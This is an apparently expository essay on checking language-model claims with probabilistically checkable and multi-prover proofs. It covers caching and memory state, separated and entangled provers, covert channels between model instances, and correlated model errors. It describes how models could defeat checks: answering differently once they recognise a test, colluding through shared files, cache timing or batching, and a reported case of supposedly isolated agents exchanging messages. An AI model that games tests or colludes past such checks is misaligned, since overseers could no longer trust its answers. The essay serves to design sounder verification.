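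Rounding can also depend on earlier requests. With prefix caching, a server stores its intermediate results for a piece of text and reuses them when later prompts start with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 multi-step tasks, sending requests one at a time so that batching could not vary. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular server program, the answers computed with and without the cache differed in 37.4 per cent of tasks. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to about four bits each raised the figure to 82.5 per cent.

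These tasks averaged about ten requests each, and an early difference could change everything after it. One-word answers would therefore probably diverge much less often. The experimenters also found no detectable net change in accuracy on school mathematics problems, because some answers became right and others became wrong.

Even so, a call that uses the cache is not strictly stateless. The prompts in a PCP check all start with the same claim and instructions, so the cache may be empty for the first question and filled for the second. This difference can reveal whether a question is the first or second of its check, which is enough to defeat the triangle test. To exploit it, a model would need weights that turn a tiny rounding difference into a chosen colour. The experiment measured accidental changes and gives no evidence that a model can do this.

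A verifier that runs its own server can turn off prefix reuse. It should then confirm that the setting works, because llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache returned a success message but left the stored results in place. The experimenters noticed this only when they checked how many tokens each request had taken from the cache.

Exact repetition is also slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of the server program SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) found that on shared servers, a single request that needs repeatable answers forces its whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56 per cent in one test. It proposes verifying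 tokens and redoing them where necessary, so that the slowdown mainly affects the requests that need repeatable answers.

### State around the model

Deployed products run a lot of software around the model's weights. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish the request that a user sees from the full text that reaches the model. That text may also contain saved memories, retrieved documents, tool results and hidden instructions. If any of these change, a second call with the same visible question gives the model different text. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a web page or database row can still change.

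The table applies their classification to the triangle test. The middle column gives one way each source of state could affect a check's second answer.

| Source of state | How it can affect the second answer | What the verifier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The product stores "A is red" and adds it to the next chat | Switch memory off, or restore the same memory before every call |
| Files and tools | The model writes its first answer to a file and later reads it | Remove the tools, or reset their files before every call |
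| Live data | A database or web page changes between the questions | Use a saved copy |
| Model updates | A new version answers the second question | Run a fixed copy of the weights |
| Routing | The service sends the second question to another model | Call one model directly |

A saved memory is the most serious of these, because it can make a new chat a continuation of the old one. The model can then name the opposite colour, as it could in a single conversation. A file has the same effect if the model can write to it in one call and read it in another.

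A model update does less damage if the verifier finishes each check before starting the next. Suppose the old version calls every corner red and the new one calls every corner blue. A single update can then guarantee a pass only in the check under way at the time, so the bound on the chance that a false claim passes all twenty checks rises from (2/3)^20 to (2/3)^19, or from 0.03 to 0.045 per cent. But if the verifier asks the first question of all twenty checks and then the second question of all twenty, an update between the two rounds lets the false claim pass every check.

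Routing between models is harmless if it depends only on the prompt, or on chance events unrelated to the check, because the service as a whole still behaves like a fixed oracle or an average over fixed oracles. But if the service sends a customer's first request to one model and later requests to a cheaper one, its answers can depend on the order of the questions, with the first model answering "red" and the second "blue".

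Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually does not let users of a managed service control model versions, routing or batching. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can control all three, but one that uses somebody else's service has to trust the operator unless it can obtain proof of which model answered.

### Programs that remember earlier questions

Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they began to design checkers for ordinary programs. In Blum and Kannan's definition, given by Fortnow and colleagues, a checker receives an input x and a program P that supposedly computes some function. It may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker should say so with high probability. If P is wrong on x, the checker should report a fault with high probability, however P behaves on other inputs.

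Suppose a program that should multiply by 7 returns 85 for the input 12, where the right answer is 84, but is correct on 99 per cent of other inputs. The checker picks a large random number, say 5,000, and runs the program on 5,000 and 5,012. The correct answers differ by 84. Each of the two inputs is close to random when seen alone, so a fixed program gets both right about 98 per cent of the time, and the difference between its answers then shows that 85 was wrong.

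A program with a memory can still pass this check with a wrong answer. It gives the correct 35,000 for the first input, detects that the second is larger by 12, and answers 35,085. The difference is 85, which matches the original error. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld addressed such programs in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (1989). These programs need not be malicious. Kilian and Rubinfeld mention hardware faults that develop over time, and software in which running one input unintentionally affects later runs.

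Kilian and Rubinfeld also worked out how much a limited memory can help a prover. Suppose the verifier can partly erase the prover's memory t times during a protocol, leaving s bits each time. Their bound is

Pr[a prover with s bits is accepted] ≤ 2^(st) · Pr[the best prover with no memory is accepted].

The proof replaces the prover with a forgetful copy that fills the s bits at random after every erasure. The copy guesses all the missing bits correctly with probability 2^(−st), in which case it behaves exactly like the original. So it is accepted at least 2^(−st) times as often.

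On the triangle, one bit that survives between the two questions gives a bound of 2 · 2/3, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. This is consistent with the trick of answering "red" first and "blue" second. In a protocol that accepts a false claim once in 1,000 runs, the same bit could raise the chance of accepting it to at most 1 in 500. But a saved note of 50 characters, at eight bits each, gives a factor of 2^400, or about 10^120. Unless the original error is extraordinarily small, the bound is therefore useful only for small leaks, not for a product's memory feature.

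In Kilian and Rubinfeld's other method, the verifier asks old questions again. It first repeats the protocol enough times that a memoryless prover would succeed with probability at most 2^(−s)/6, and records the m questions and their answers. Then, 3m times, it picks one of the m questions at random, asks it again, and rejects if the answer has changed.

The method works because s bits can take only 2^s values. For each value, the prover's next answer follows some fixed function, so the prover is always using one of 2^s functions. The probability that the verifier's coins would let at least one of these functions pass on its own is at most 2^s · 2^(−s)/6, or 1/6. Otherwise, whichever function the prover is using when the verifier repeats a question disagrees with the recorded answers in at least one place. Each repeated question finds a disagreement with probability at least 1/m, so the chance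 that 3m repeated questions all miss is at most e^(−3), about 5 per cent. The total error is below 22 per cent, and the verifier can reduce it further.

This allows the verifier to turn a checker for fixed programs into an "adaptive checker", one that also works against programs with a limited memory. But the verifier must know the limit in advance, and a product that keeps adding to its memory may not have a limit. The honest prover must also be deterministic, as Kilian and Rubinfeld point out, because a prover that answers at random might contradict itself and fail. With m = 100, the verifier repeats 300 questions, and an honest model whose answer changes 1 per cent of the time would pass all of them only about 5 per cent of the time.

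### Models that recognise tests

The theorem still holds if a model can tell from the wording of a prompt that the prompt comes from a verifier. The wording is the same for every position, so the answers still form a fixed text, and knowing that a test is under way doesn't reveal which edge the verifier has chosen. The model's behaviour outside the test doesn't matter, because it can't make a triangle two-colourable.

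It does matter when the claim is about the model itself. If a developer tries 300 random questions and every answer is right, the developer might conclude that the model's error rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would get all 300 right at most about 5 per cent of the time. That conclusion assumes that the model answers test questions the same way as any others. If it recognises them, it can answer all of them correctly and still be wrong on every question from a customer.

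Such a model may be stateless. On the square, it could give a correct colouring whenever the prompt looks like a test and colour every corner red otherwise. Its answers are fixed, but they form two tables, and the verifier reads only the one for tests. As with the prompt that names the edge, the answer depends on something besides the position.

To draw conclusions about ordinary use, the verifier should sample from ordinary use. It can record every answer customers receive and later check a random 5 per cent of them. Because the verifier selects the sample after the model has answered, the answers cannot depend on the selection. If the model gives 60 wrong answers and the check reliably detects wrong answers, the probability that the verifier misses all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The model may detect that any follow-up questions are part of a check, but it can no longer change the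 recorded answer.

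## The theorem that separated provers can stand in for a fixed proof

A verifier that cannot make a prover forget its earlier questions can divide the questions among several provers that cannot talk to each other. Fortnow and colleagues compare such provers to two bank robbery suspects who, if innocent, can convince the police more easily by giving matching accounts in separate rooms. In a *multi-prover proof*, the provers may agree on any strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questioning starts. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced this model, mainly for cryptography. In 1988 Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved (journal version 1994) that a verifier with separated provers can check exactly the same claims as a verifier with a fixed oracle.

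Besides separating the provers, the verifier must test whether they are answering from the same proof. Otherwise, if it asks one prover about the first end of an edge and another about the second, they can pass every triangle check by having the first always answer "red" and the second always answer "blue". Each prover behaves like a fixed oracle, but one has an all-red triangle and the other an all-blue triangle.

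### From separated provers to a written table

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. In any protocol with separated provers, the verifier can replace the provers with a table that has an entry for every reply they might have to give. Each entry's address consists of the prover's number, the round, and all the messages the verifier has sent that prover so far. The address leaves out messages to the other provers because this prover could not have seen them.

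If the claim is true, the honest provers' answers fill the table, and the verifier accepts as often as before. If the claim is false, no table can make the verifier accept more often than the best dishonest provers can, since provers could memorise the table and answer from it.

This conversion preserves the protocol's soundness but cannot improve it. The red-and-blue strategy above also becomes a legitimate table, with six entries because each corner appears once for each prover.

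### Half a million provers

For the other half, Fortnow and colleagues convert a test that is sound against fixed oracles into one that is sound against separated provers. The original test asks at most n^k questions with one-bit answers, where n is the length of the claim. It accepts a false claim with probability below 2^(−n), whichever fixed oracle answers.

1. The verifier puts 4n^(k+1) provers in a secret random order.
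2. It runs the test and puts each question to the next n provers in the order.
3. If all n give the same answer, it uses that answer. If even one disagrees, it rejects the claim.
4. When the test ends, it accepts if the test accepts.

Each prover gets at most one question, so memory doesn't help. Honest provers all answer from the same proof, so they always agree and pass as often as the proof would.

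Dishonest provers may each have a different table. To bound their chances, the proof compares them with a hypothetical *majority oracle*, which answers every possible question as most of the provers would (and either way if there is a tie). Because this oracle is fixed, the test accepts it with probability below 2^(−n). The provers can do better only if the verifier uses an answer that differs from the majority oracle's, which requires all n provers chosen for some question to be in the minority.

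At most half of the provers, or 2n^(k+1), can be in the minority on any question. The verifier uses at most n^(k+1) provers in the whole test, so at least 3n^(k+1) are still available whenever it picks a new group. Each prover it picks is therefore in the minority with probability at most 2/3, and all n are with probability at most (2/3)^n. There are at most n^k questions, so

Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ 2^(−n) + n^k · (2/3)^n < (n^k + 1)(2/3)^n.

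With n = 50 and k = 2, the test has up to 2,500 questions. The verifier needs 500,000 provers, of which it questions at most 125,000, and the bound on the error is about 4 in a million. With n = 20, it needs 32,000 provers and the bound is 12 per cent. With n = 10, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. For larger n, the verifier can reduce the error by running the protocol several times in a row.

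The protocol is also fragile because it requires unanimity. Even if each honest prover errs independently once in 100,000 answers, 125,000 provers will all be right only about 29 per cent of the time.

### Two provers and a cross-check

Two provers are enough if the verifier questions them differently. In the version that Babai and colleagues describe, the verifier asks Prover 1 all the questions in a check and asks Prover 2 just one of them, chosen at random. The verifier accepts if Prover 1's answers pass the check and Prover 2's answer matches Prover 1's answer to the same question. Prover 2 takes the place of the second copy of the program in the 1991 paper on checking computations.

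Prover 1 sees the whole check, so it can adapt its answers. Prover 2 sees a single position and does not know which check it came from, so its answers form a fixed table. Let ε be the highest probability with which the test accepts a fixed oracle on a false claim, and let q be the number of positions in a check. With probability at least 1 − ε, the verifier chooses a check that Prover 2's table would fail. To pass it, Prover 1 must depart from the table in at least one position, and the verifier picks that position for Prover 2 with probability at least 1/q. Hence

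Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)/q.

On the triangle, the verifier asks Prover 1 for the colours of both ends of an edge and Prover 2 for the colour of one end. Here ε is 2/3 and q is 2, so the provers pass with probability at most 5/6. They can reach this bound by agreeing that A is red, B is blue and C is red. They then fail only on edge CA, where Prover 1 must change the colour of one end to make the two differ. Half the time, the verifier asks Prover 2 about that end, and their answers don't match.

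This is the odd-cycle game with three corners. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which each prover gets one corner. Their colours must agree if they get the same corner and differ if they get neighbouring corners. The two versions are equivalent because Prover 1 must give the two ends of its edge opposite colours, so one colour determines the other.

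The cross-check also works for logical formulas. A clause is a condition such as "x or not y or z", and the claim is that some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. The verifier asks Prover 1 for the values of the three variables in a random clause and asks Prover 2 for the value of one of them. If the claim is false, every fixed assignment fails at least one clause, so with m clauses the provers pass with probability at most 1 − 1/(3m), or 2,999/3,000 for 1,000 clauses. But if a PCP check reads three bits and a fixed proof of a false claim passes at most half the time, two provers pass at most 5/6 of the time, however long the proof is.

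For a test with up to n^c questions, Babai and colleagues show that cheating provers escape detection in one round with probability at most 1 − n^(−c). Repeating the check n^(c+1) times brings the error below e^(−n). With n = 50 and c = 2, this takes 125,000 rounds and more than 300 million questions. The two-prover form therefore needs fewer provers but not fewer questions, though its error is far smaller than with half a million provers.

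The verifier must finish each round before it starts the next. The provers may talk to each other between rounds, just as a single prover may recolour the triangle between checks, and the bounds for the separate rounds still multiply.

### Provers that share entangled particles

These bounds assume that the provers share only a strategy and perhaps some random numbers, but quantum physics also allows them to share entangled particles. Measurements on two such particles can be correlated in ways that no shared table can reproduce, although neither prover can use these correlations to send a message.

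On the triangle, each prover can measure one particle of an entangled pair at an angle that depends on its question. Each result is red or blue with equal probability. With a suitable pair, the two results agree with probability cos²(d), where d is the difference between the angles. In one version of the strategy that Cleve and colleagues describe, Prover 1 uses 0° for edge AB, 60° for BC and 120° for CA. It gives the first corner named the colour it measured and the other corner the opposite colour. Prover 2 uses 15° for A, 75° for B and 135° for C.

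If the verifier asks Prover 2 about the first corner of the edge, the angles differ by 15°, and the results agree with probability cos²(15°), or about 0.933. If it asks about the second corner, the angles differ by 75° or 105°, and the results need to differ, which also happens with probability 0.933. The provers therefore win 93.3 per cent of the time on every pair of questions, compared with 83.3 per cent for classical provers. Cleve and colleagues proved that no quantum strategy can do better.

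Physicists at Oxford have played the game with two strontium ions about two metres apart. *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* reports 101,000 rounds on cycles of 3 to 27 corners. On average, the ions reached 97.8 per cent of the winning rate quantum theory allows. They clearly beat the best classical strategy on cycles of up to 19 corners, and on the triangle their winning rate was about 26 standard errors above the classical limit of 5/6.

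The triangle test still works against entangled provers, but less effectively. They pass twenty rounds about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent for classical provers. To bring the error down to 0.03 per cent, the verifier needs about 117 rounds instead of 45. Cleve and colleagues also proved that if each prover answers with a single bit, entangled provers can win with certainty only when classical provers can too.

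With longer answers, the cross-check can fail completely. In the magic square game, the provers claim to have a three-by-three grid of 0s and 1s in which every row has an even number of ones and every column an odd number. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total number of ones even and the columns would make it odd. The verifier asks Prover 1 to fill in a random row or column and asks Prover 2 for one of the three cells in that line. The best fixed grid gets five of the six lines right, so classical provers win at most 17/18 of the time, while entangled provers can win every time.

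The provers share two entangled pairs and assign a measurement to each cell. The three measurements in any row or column are compatible, meaning Prover 1 can make them in any order without affecting the results. The results always have the required parity, and Prover 2 always gets the same value as Prover 1 for the shared cell. But measurements that don't share a row or column can be incompatible, so the provers never need a single grid with all nine values filled in.

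Cleve and colleagues rewrote the game as a formula of 24 clauses, four for each row and column. No choice of values satisfies it, but entangled provers pass the clause-and-variable check every time.

| Test | Best fixed oracle | Separated classical provers with cross-check | Entangled provers with cross-check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triangle | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.933 |
| Cycle of five corners | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.976 |
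| Magic square | 5/6 | 17/18 | 1 |
| Formula of 24 clauses | 23/24 | 71/72 | 1 |

Colouring tests can fail in the same way if they allow more colours. Cleve and colleagues describe a graph with 32,768 vertices that has no valid colouring with 16 colours, but entangled provers can always pass the 16-colour test on it.

The proof that two provers can convince a verifier of every true claim in NEXP relied on the cross-check, so it did not cover entangled provers. In 2012 Ito and Vidick proved the result for entangled provers, using four provers and many rounds, in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*. They kept most of the protocol of Babai and colleagues, including a test for functions that are linear in each variable when the others stay fixed. One such function is g(x, y) = xy + 2. When y = 3, its values at x = 1, 2 and 4 are 5, 8 and 14, which lie on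 a straight line.

In half of the tests, the verifier sends the same random point to three provers and requires equal answers. In the other half, it sends them three points that differ only in one coordinate and requires the answers to lie on a line. Each prover sees only a random point, so it cannot tell which test is being run. Honest provers can pass without entanglement by all answering from the same function that is linear in each coordinate. Ito and Vidick proved that entangled provers who pass with high probability are practically indistinguishable from provers who choose one such function before the questions arrive and answer from it, as a fixed oracle would.

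Provers on ordinary computers, including copies of a language model, share no entangled particles, so the classical bounds apply to them if they really are separate. But unusual correlations could have other sources. Answers are *no-signalling* if each prover's answer reveals nothing about the other's question. *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers* (Kempe and Regev, 2009) points out that this condition alone would allow provers to win the odd-cycle game every time. For each pair of questions, an imaginary device could pick the first colour by a coin toss and then choose the second to satisfy the rule. Each prover would see only a fair coin toss. Separated provers cannot build such a device, but its correlations become relevant when a single prover receives both questions in encrypted form.

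### Many rounds at once

A verifier could save time by sending each prover the questions for all the rounds at once. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser assumed in 1988 that parallel rounds would behave independently as long as the provers could not communicate, and claimed on that basis that protocols with many rounds could be reduced to one or two. In the journal version, they withdrew the claims, called the assumption "fallacious" and gave a counterexample.

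In their game, each prover receives a random bit and may either keep it or change it to 1. The provers win if they end up with different bits. Their best chance is 1/2, which they achieve if Prover 1 always ends with 1 and Prover 2 always keeps its bit. If two parallel rounds were independent, the best chance of winning both would be 1/4.

The provers can do better by looking at both rounds together. Each keeps its bits if both are 0, and otherwise changes both to 1. A prover then has two zeros with probability 1/4 and two ones with probability 3/4. The provers win both rounds when one has zeros and the other has ones, which happens with probability 2 · 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/8. Their chance of winning any single round has fallen from 1/2 to 3/8, but they now win both rounds or neither. They could not do this if the rounds were played in sequence, because each would have to answer in the first round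 before seeing its bit for the second.

Raz later proved in *A parallel repetition theorem* that the error in any one-round game with two provers does fall exponentially with the number of parallel rounds. The rate depends only on the original error and the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and it can be much slower than for independent rounds. In *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, Raz showed that for the game on an odd cycle with m corners, the chance of winning n parallel rounds is at least 1 − C√n/m, where C is a fixed constant.

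The difference between sequential and parallel rounds is large on long cycles. On a cycle with 1,001 corners, the provers' chance of winning a million sequential rounds is about 1 in 10^217. According to Kempe and Regev, if the provers play about m² rounds in parallel on a cycle with m corners, their chance of winning them all stays above a fixed positive constant, however large m is.

For the triangle, a result about entangled provers also limits what classical provers can do. Kempe and Regev cite a theorem that the winning probabilities of entangled provers in this type of game multiply exactly over parallel rounds. Entangled provers therefore win all twenty parallel rounds on the triangle with probability 0.933^20, or about 25 per cent. Classical provers cannot do better than entangled ones, and they can reach 2.6 per cent by playing each round separately, so their best chance lies between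 2.6 and 25 per cent. To reduce the error to 0.03 per cent in a single exchange, the verifier can send 117 pairs of questions at once.

### Messages carried by the verifier

Separated provers cannot talk to each other, but a small change to the triangle check lets them pass information through the verifier. The verifier again asks Prover 1 for the colours of both ends of an edge. It then always asks Prover 2 about the end that Prover 1 called red, instead of choosing an end at random. Prover 2 can now answer "red" every time, and the provers always pass.

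A verifier could easily make this mistake with a real document. Suppose Prover 1 marks each of a report's figures as correct or incorrect, and the verifier asks Prover 2 only about the figures marked incorrect. Prover 2 can then say "incorrect" every time without checking them, so the verifier learns nothing when the two provers agree.

The cross-check must choose at random from Prover 1's positions, but some other links between the provers are harmless. For example, the protocol with half a million provers still works with sequential queries, because the majority oracle is fixed.

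The verifier can also help the provers without passing on a readable message. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2019) discusses a two-prover scheme for committing to a bit. The provers share a secret random string w. The verifier sends a random string r to Prover 2. To commit to 0, Prover 2 replies with w. To commit to 1, it replies with w after flipping the bits wherever r has a 1. Later, Prover 1 reveals w, and the verifier can work out which bit the provers chose.

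Prover 1 could change the bit without knowing r if the provers shared a no-signalling device. The device would give each prover a random string. The two strings would be identical if Prover 1 chose 0, and would differ exactly where r has a 1 if it chose 1. Neither string alone would reveal anything about the other prover's input. A verifier might accidentally supply these correlations if it carries on other exchanges with both provers before the bit is revealed. Crépeau and Yang therefore argue that a proof of soundness has to rule this out. In an earlier version of their paper, they say they are not calling any existing protocol unsound, only its proof incomplete.

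The usual precaution is for the verifier to choose all its questions before it contacts any prover. Crépeau and Yang observe that this is possible in the protocol of Babai and colleagues, because the questions to Prover 1 do not depend on its answers. They also propose a less restrictive arrangement with a separate verifier for each prover. These verifiers do not communicate during the questioning, and a final verifier only reads their results and decides. For the triangle, a single verifier can simply draw both the edge and the corner for Prover 2 before it sends its first question.

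## Copies of one language model as separate provers

A company that offers a language model usually runs many instances of it at once, each in its own conversation. A verifier could question two of these instances as separate provers. The theorem about separated provers applies even if the two have the same weights and training and prepared their answers together. The guarantee fails only if information about one prover's question reaches the other before it answers.

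### What the copies may share

In the definition Guan and colleagues use, a prover's messages may depend on the claim, the strategy the provers agreed on, and its own conversation with the verifier. The agreed strategy includes identical weights, prepared answers, and any habit from training that leads both copies to make the same choice without communicating. On the triangle, the cross-check's bound of 5/6 holds for every pair of strategies, so two copies trained to cheat together cannot exceed it. The same bound applies to models from two different companies, because they could agree on the same strategy.

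Honest provers also need something in common, such as a convention for which of a square's two correct colourings to use.

Identical copies can give the verifier a stronger guarantee than unrelated provers, as long as it knows they are identical. Suppose it asks each of two provers for the colour of one end of an edge. If the provers are unrelated, one can always answer "red" and the other "blue". Two copies restored from the same saved state, including the random seed, can't do this if their prompts differ only in the corner, because for each copy, nothing in its state or prompt identifies which copy it is. They compute the same colour for the same corner, so they act as a fixed oracle and pass with probability at most 2/3.

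A verifier that can restore a model's state before each question doesn't need separated provers. Guan and colleagues show that using separated provers instead divides the guaranteed chance of rejecting a false claim by the number of questions, as in the cross-check. For a test with 100 questions and an error of 1/2, this raises the error bound to 0.995, so the verifier needs about 2,760 rounds instead of 20 to bring the error below one in a million.

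Conversely, the verifier can run any multi-prover protocol with a single model by restoring the starting state before each prover's part, and the error stays the same. A verifier that controls the machine therefore has little reason to use the cross-check. The cross-check is more useful to a verifier that can keep two instances apart but can't tell what either is running.

### Experiments with trained provers

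Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained neural networks as both provers and verifiers. Their verifier has no fixed list of questions. It learns from labelled examples what to ask and when to believe the answers. They compared five protocols with a verifier that decides alone:

| Protocol | Provers | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| adp | 1 | The prover sends one message, and the verifier decides |
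| nip | 1 | The verifier questions the prover over several rounds |
| mnip | 2 | The verifier questions two provers separately, and both want it to accept |
| debate | 2 | The provers argue for opposite verdicts |
| mac | 2 | The verifier gets one message without knowing whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover sent it |

The mnip protocol is the one that matches the theorem. Hammond and Adam-Day treat it as a game in which the verifier tries to minimise the sum of its worst error rate on true claims and its worst error rate on false ones, while the provers try to get every claim accepted. If the verifier picks its strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can, the game's equilibria, within a stated tolerance, are exactly the valid multi-prover proofs, meaning those for which the two error rates add up to less than 1.

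This result doesn't guarantee that training will find such an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day call the task "far from straightforward", partly because ordinary training reduces the average error instead of the worst one.

Their first experiment used 10,000 pairs of small graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs were the same apart from the order of their points. With one prover, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, but with mnip it did no better than before. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task's simple solution, which is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. This is harder for the verifier to learn with two provers.

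The second experiment used a dataset of 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct Python program and a copy containing a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both over eight rounds, each time on the conversations in which the model had received a reward.

Every protocol improved modestly on a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, about 11 per cent, came from nip and mnip. To estimate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test example ten times and counted the examples on which the verifier was wrong every time. Mnip did best on this measure. They then changed the training so that the verifier sometimes learned from the true verdict instead of its own. All the protocols improved on the worst-case measure, and debate did particularly well,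 so the ranking depends partly on how the models are trained.

These results give little evidence about whether separating the provers helps. The one-prover protocol gained about as much accuracy as the two-prover one. In the two mnip conversations that Hammond and Adam-Day print, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. In one, it asks Prover 1 how a loop builds a fraction and Prover 2 whether the order of operations could cause an error. Both defend the program, and the verifier accepts it. Answers to such different questions could hardly have contradicted each other, so separating the provers did not help the verifier in either conversation.

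A verifier that writes its own questions can also break the separation by telling one prover what the other said. In one of the debate transcripts, the verifier asks a prover for an alternative "given the explanation about sorting" from the other prover. Debaters may hear each other's arguments, but in a multi-prover proof this question would leak information from one prover to the other.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from measurements of average error over a set of tasks. The 11 per cent gain is an average. The worst-case measure is closer to a guarantee, but it covers only the provers that this training produced, and a prover better at deception might have done better. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method, in its current form, should not be taken to guarantee safety.

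Later work has moved further from the theorem. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, researchers have mainly used games between provers and verifiers to train models whose outputs a weaker verifier can check more easily. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes one such game, whose equilibria are models that faithfully translate solutions into a checkable form. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses models without further training and examines whether the verifier's verdict can separate reliable answers to expert questions from answers that a system should withhold. It states that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to this setting.

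### Channels between instances

Even with a strict test, the verifier has to trust that the provers are separate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a protocol in which ordinary programs act as provers and certify that a logical formula has no solution. The paper notes that a verifier cannot check whether a prover has memory or whether two provers are independent.

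Leaking one bit between the provers can break the cross-check. On the triangle, provers using the strategy that reaches 5/6 fail only when the verifier gives Prover 1 edge CA and asks Prover 2 about C, because Prover 1 has to call C blue and Prover 2 calls it red. If Prover 1 can tell Prover 2 whether its edge is CA, Prover 2 will also call C blue in that case, and they pass every time.

A leak that works only occasionally helps the provers less. If the signal gets through in a fraction p of rounds, independently of the questions, the provers pass a round with probability at most 5/6 + p/6. With p = 0.1, their chance of passing all twenty rounds is at most 3.9 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent without the leak.

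**Files, tools and networks.** A model that only receives a prompt and returns text has few ways to send such a signal. A model acting as an agent has many more, because it can run programs, use tools and often reach a network. If two agents can write to the same folder, one can signal the other by creating an empty file. Restoring an agent's saved state does not remove the file, so the channel stays open. Guan and colleagues stress that their guarantee fails if the prover has external storage that the verifier does not restore along with the model.

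The largest documented failure of isolation happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If a verifier had questioned any two of them as separate provers, it would have had no guaranteed limit on how often they could get a false claim accepted.

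Prefix caching makes a server respond faster when it has recently processed the same opening text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these time differences to detect caches shared between customers, and found them at seven providers, including OpenAI. They were concerned about privacy, since a customer could learn from a fast response that somebody else had recently sent the same text.

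Two provers could use the same effect to communicate. One would send a prearranged text to the service, and the other would later send the same text and time the response. The provers would need a clock and the ability to make requests, so this is a risk with agents but not with a model that only answers the verifier.

By 2026, most providers kept a separate cache for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey investigated whether a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes on many customers' requests under shared credentials, might undo this separation. But a verifier will probably run both provers from its own account, where they may share a cache even if the provider keeps different customers' caches completely separate. To prevent this, the verifier would have to turn caching off or use accounts with separate caches.

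**Shared batches.** Batch size affects rounding, so Prover 1 could in principle write a longer reply when its edge is CA, to keep the batch larger while the server works on Prover 2's answer. As with the prefix cache, the measured differences give no evidence that a model could exploit this. A verifier with its own server can prevent it by running the provers one at a time, with nothing else in the batch and an empty cache, or by using routines whose results do not depend on batch size.

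A verifier can sometimes show that two instances are not independent, though it cannot prove that they are. It could train two copies to cheat on the triangle test and count how often they pass. Separated copies cannot pass more than 83.3 per cent of rounds on average. A pass rate of 87 per cent over 1,000 rounds would be about three standard errors above this limit and strong evidence of a channel between them. A rate below the limit would prove little, because the copies might have failed to find a channel that exists.

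### When agreement is evidence

The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how often dishonest provers could pass it using the best strategy agreed in advance. If a verifier just asked two copies whether the triangle has a two-colouring, dishonest copies could have agreed to say yes, so a verifier who doesn't trust them would learn nothing from their agreement. Passing twenty rounds of the cross-check is much better evidence, because separated provers making a false claim can do that at most 2.6 per cent of the time.

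Language models often make the same mistakes. Many people who ask a second model to confirm an answer are relying on the weaker kind of agreement, and may assume that two honest models would rarely make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 models were wrong on 160 of the questions. Each of these had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular would have attracted about 23 per cent of the models. Instead, its share varied from question to question, spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent. On one question all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

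*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This rate was about two percentage points higher when the same company had made both models, so choosing models from different companies removes little of the overlap. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, which suggests that the overlap will not disappear as models improve.

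Agreement between two models is less reliable when they tend to make the same mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, they share a wrong answer on 1.3 per cent of questions, and about 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they instead fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of them, they share a wrong answer on 12 per cent of all questions, and about 13 per cent of their agreed answers are wrong. Two identical copies that always give the same output for the same prompt agree on every question, so 20 per cent of their agreed answers are wrong and the second copy adds no information.

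Two models can often agree on wrong answers without being unusually alike, because some wrong options attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It samples each model five times per question, which gives 25 pairings of answers for any two models. It leaves out the pairings in which both answers are right and calculates how many of the rest share a wrong answer.

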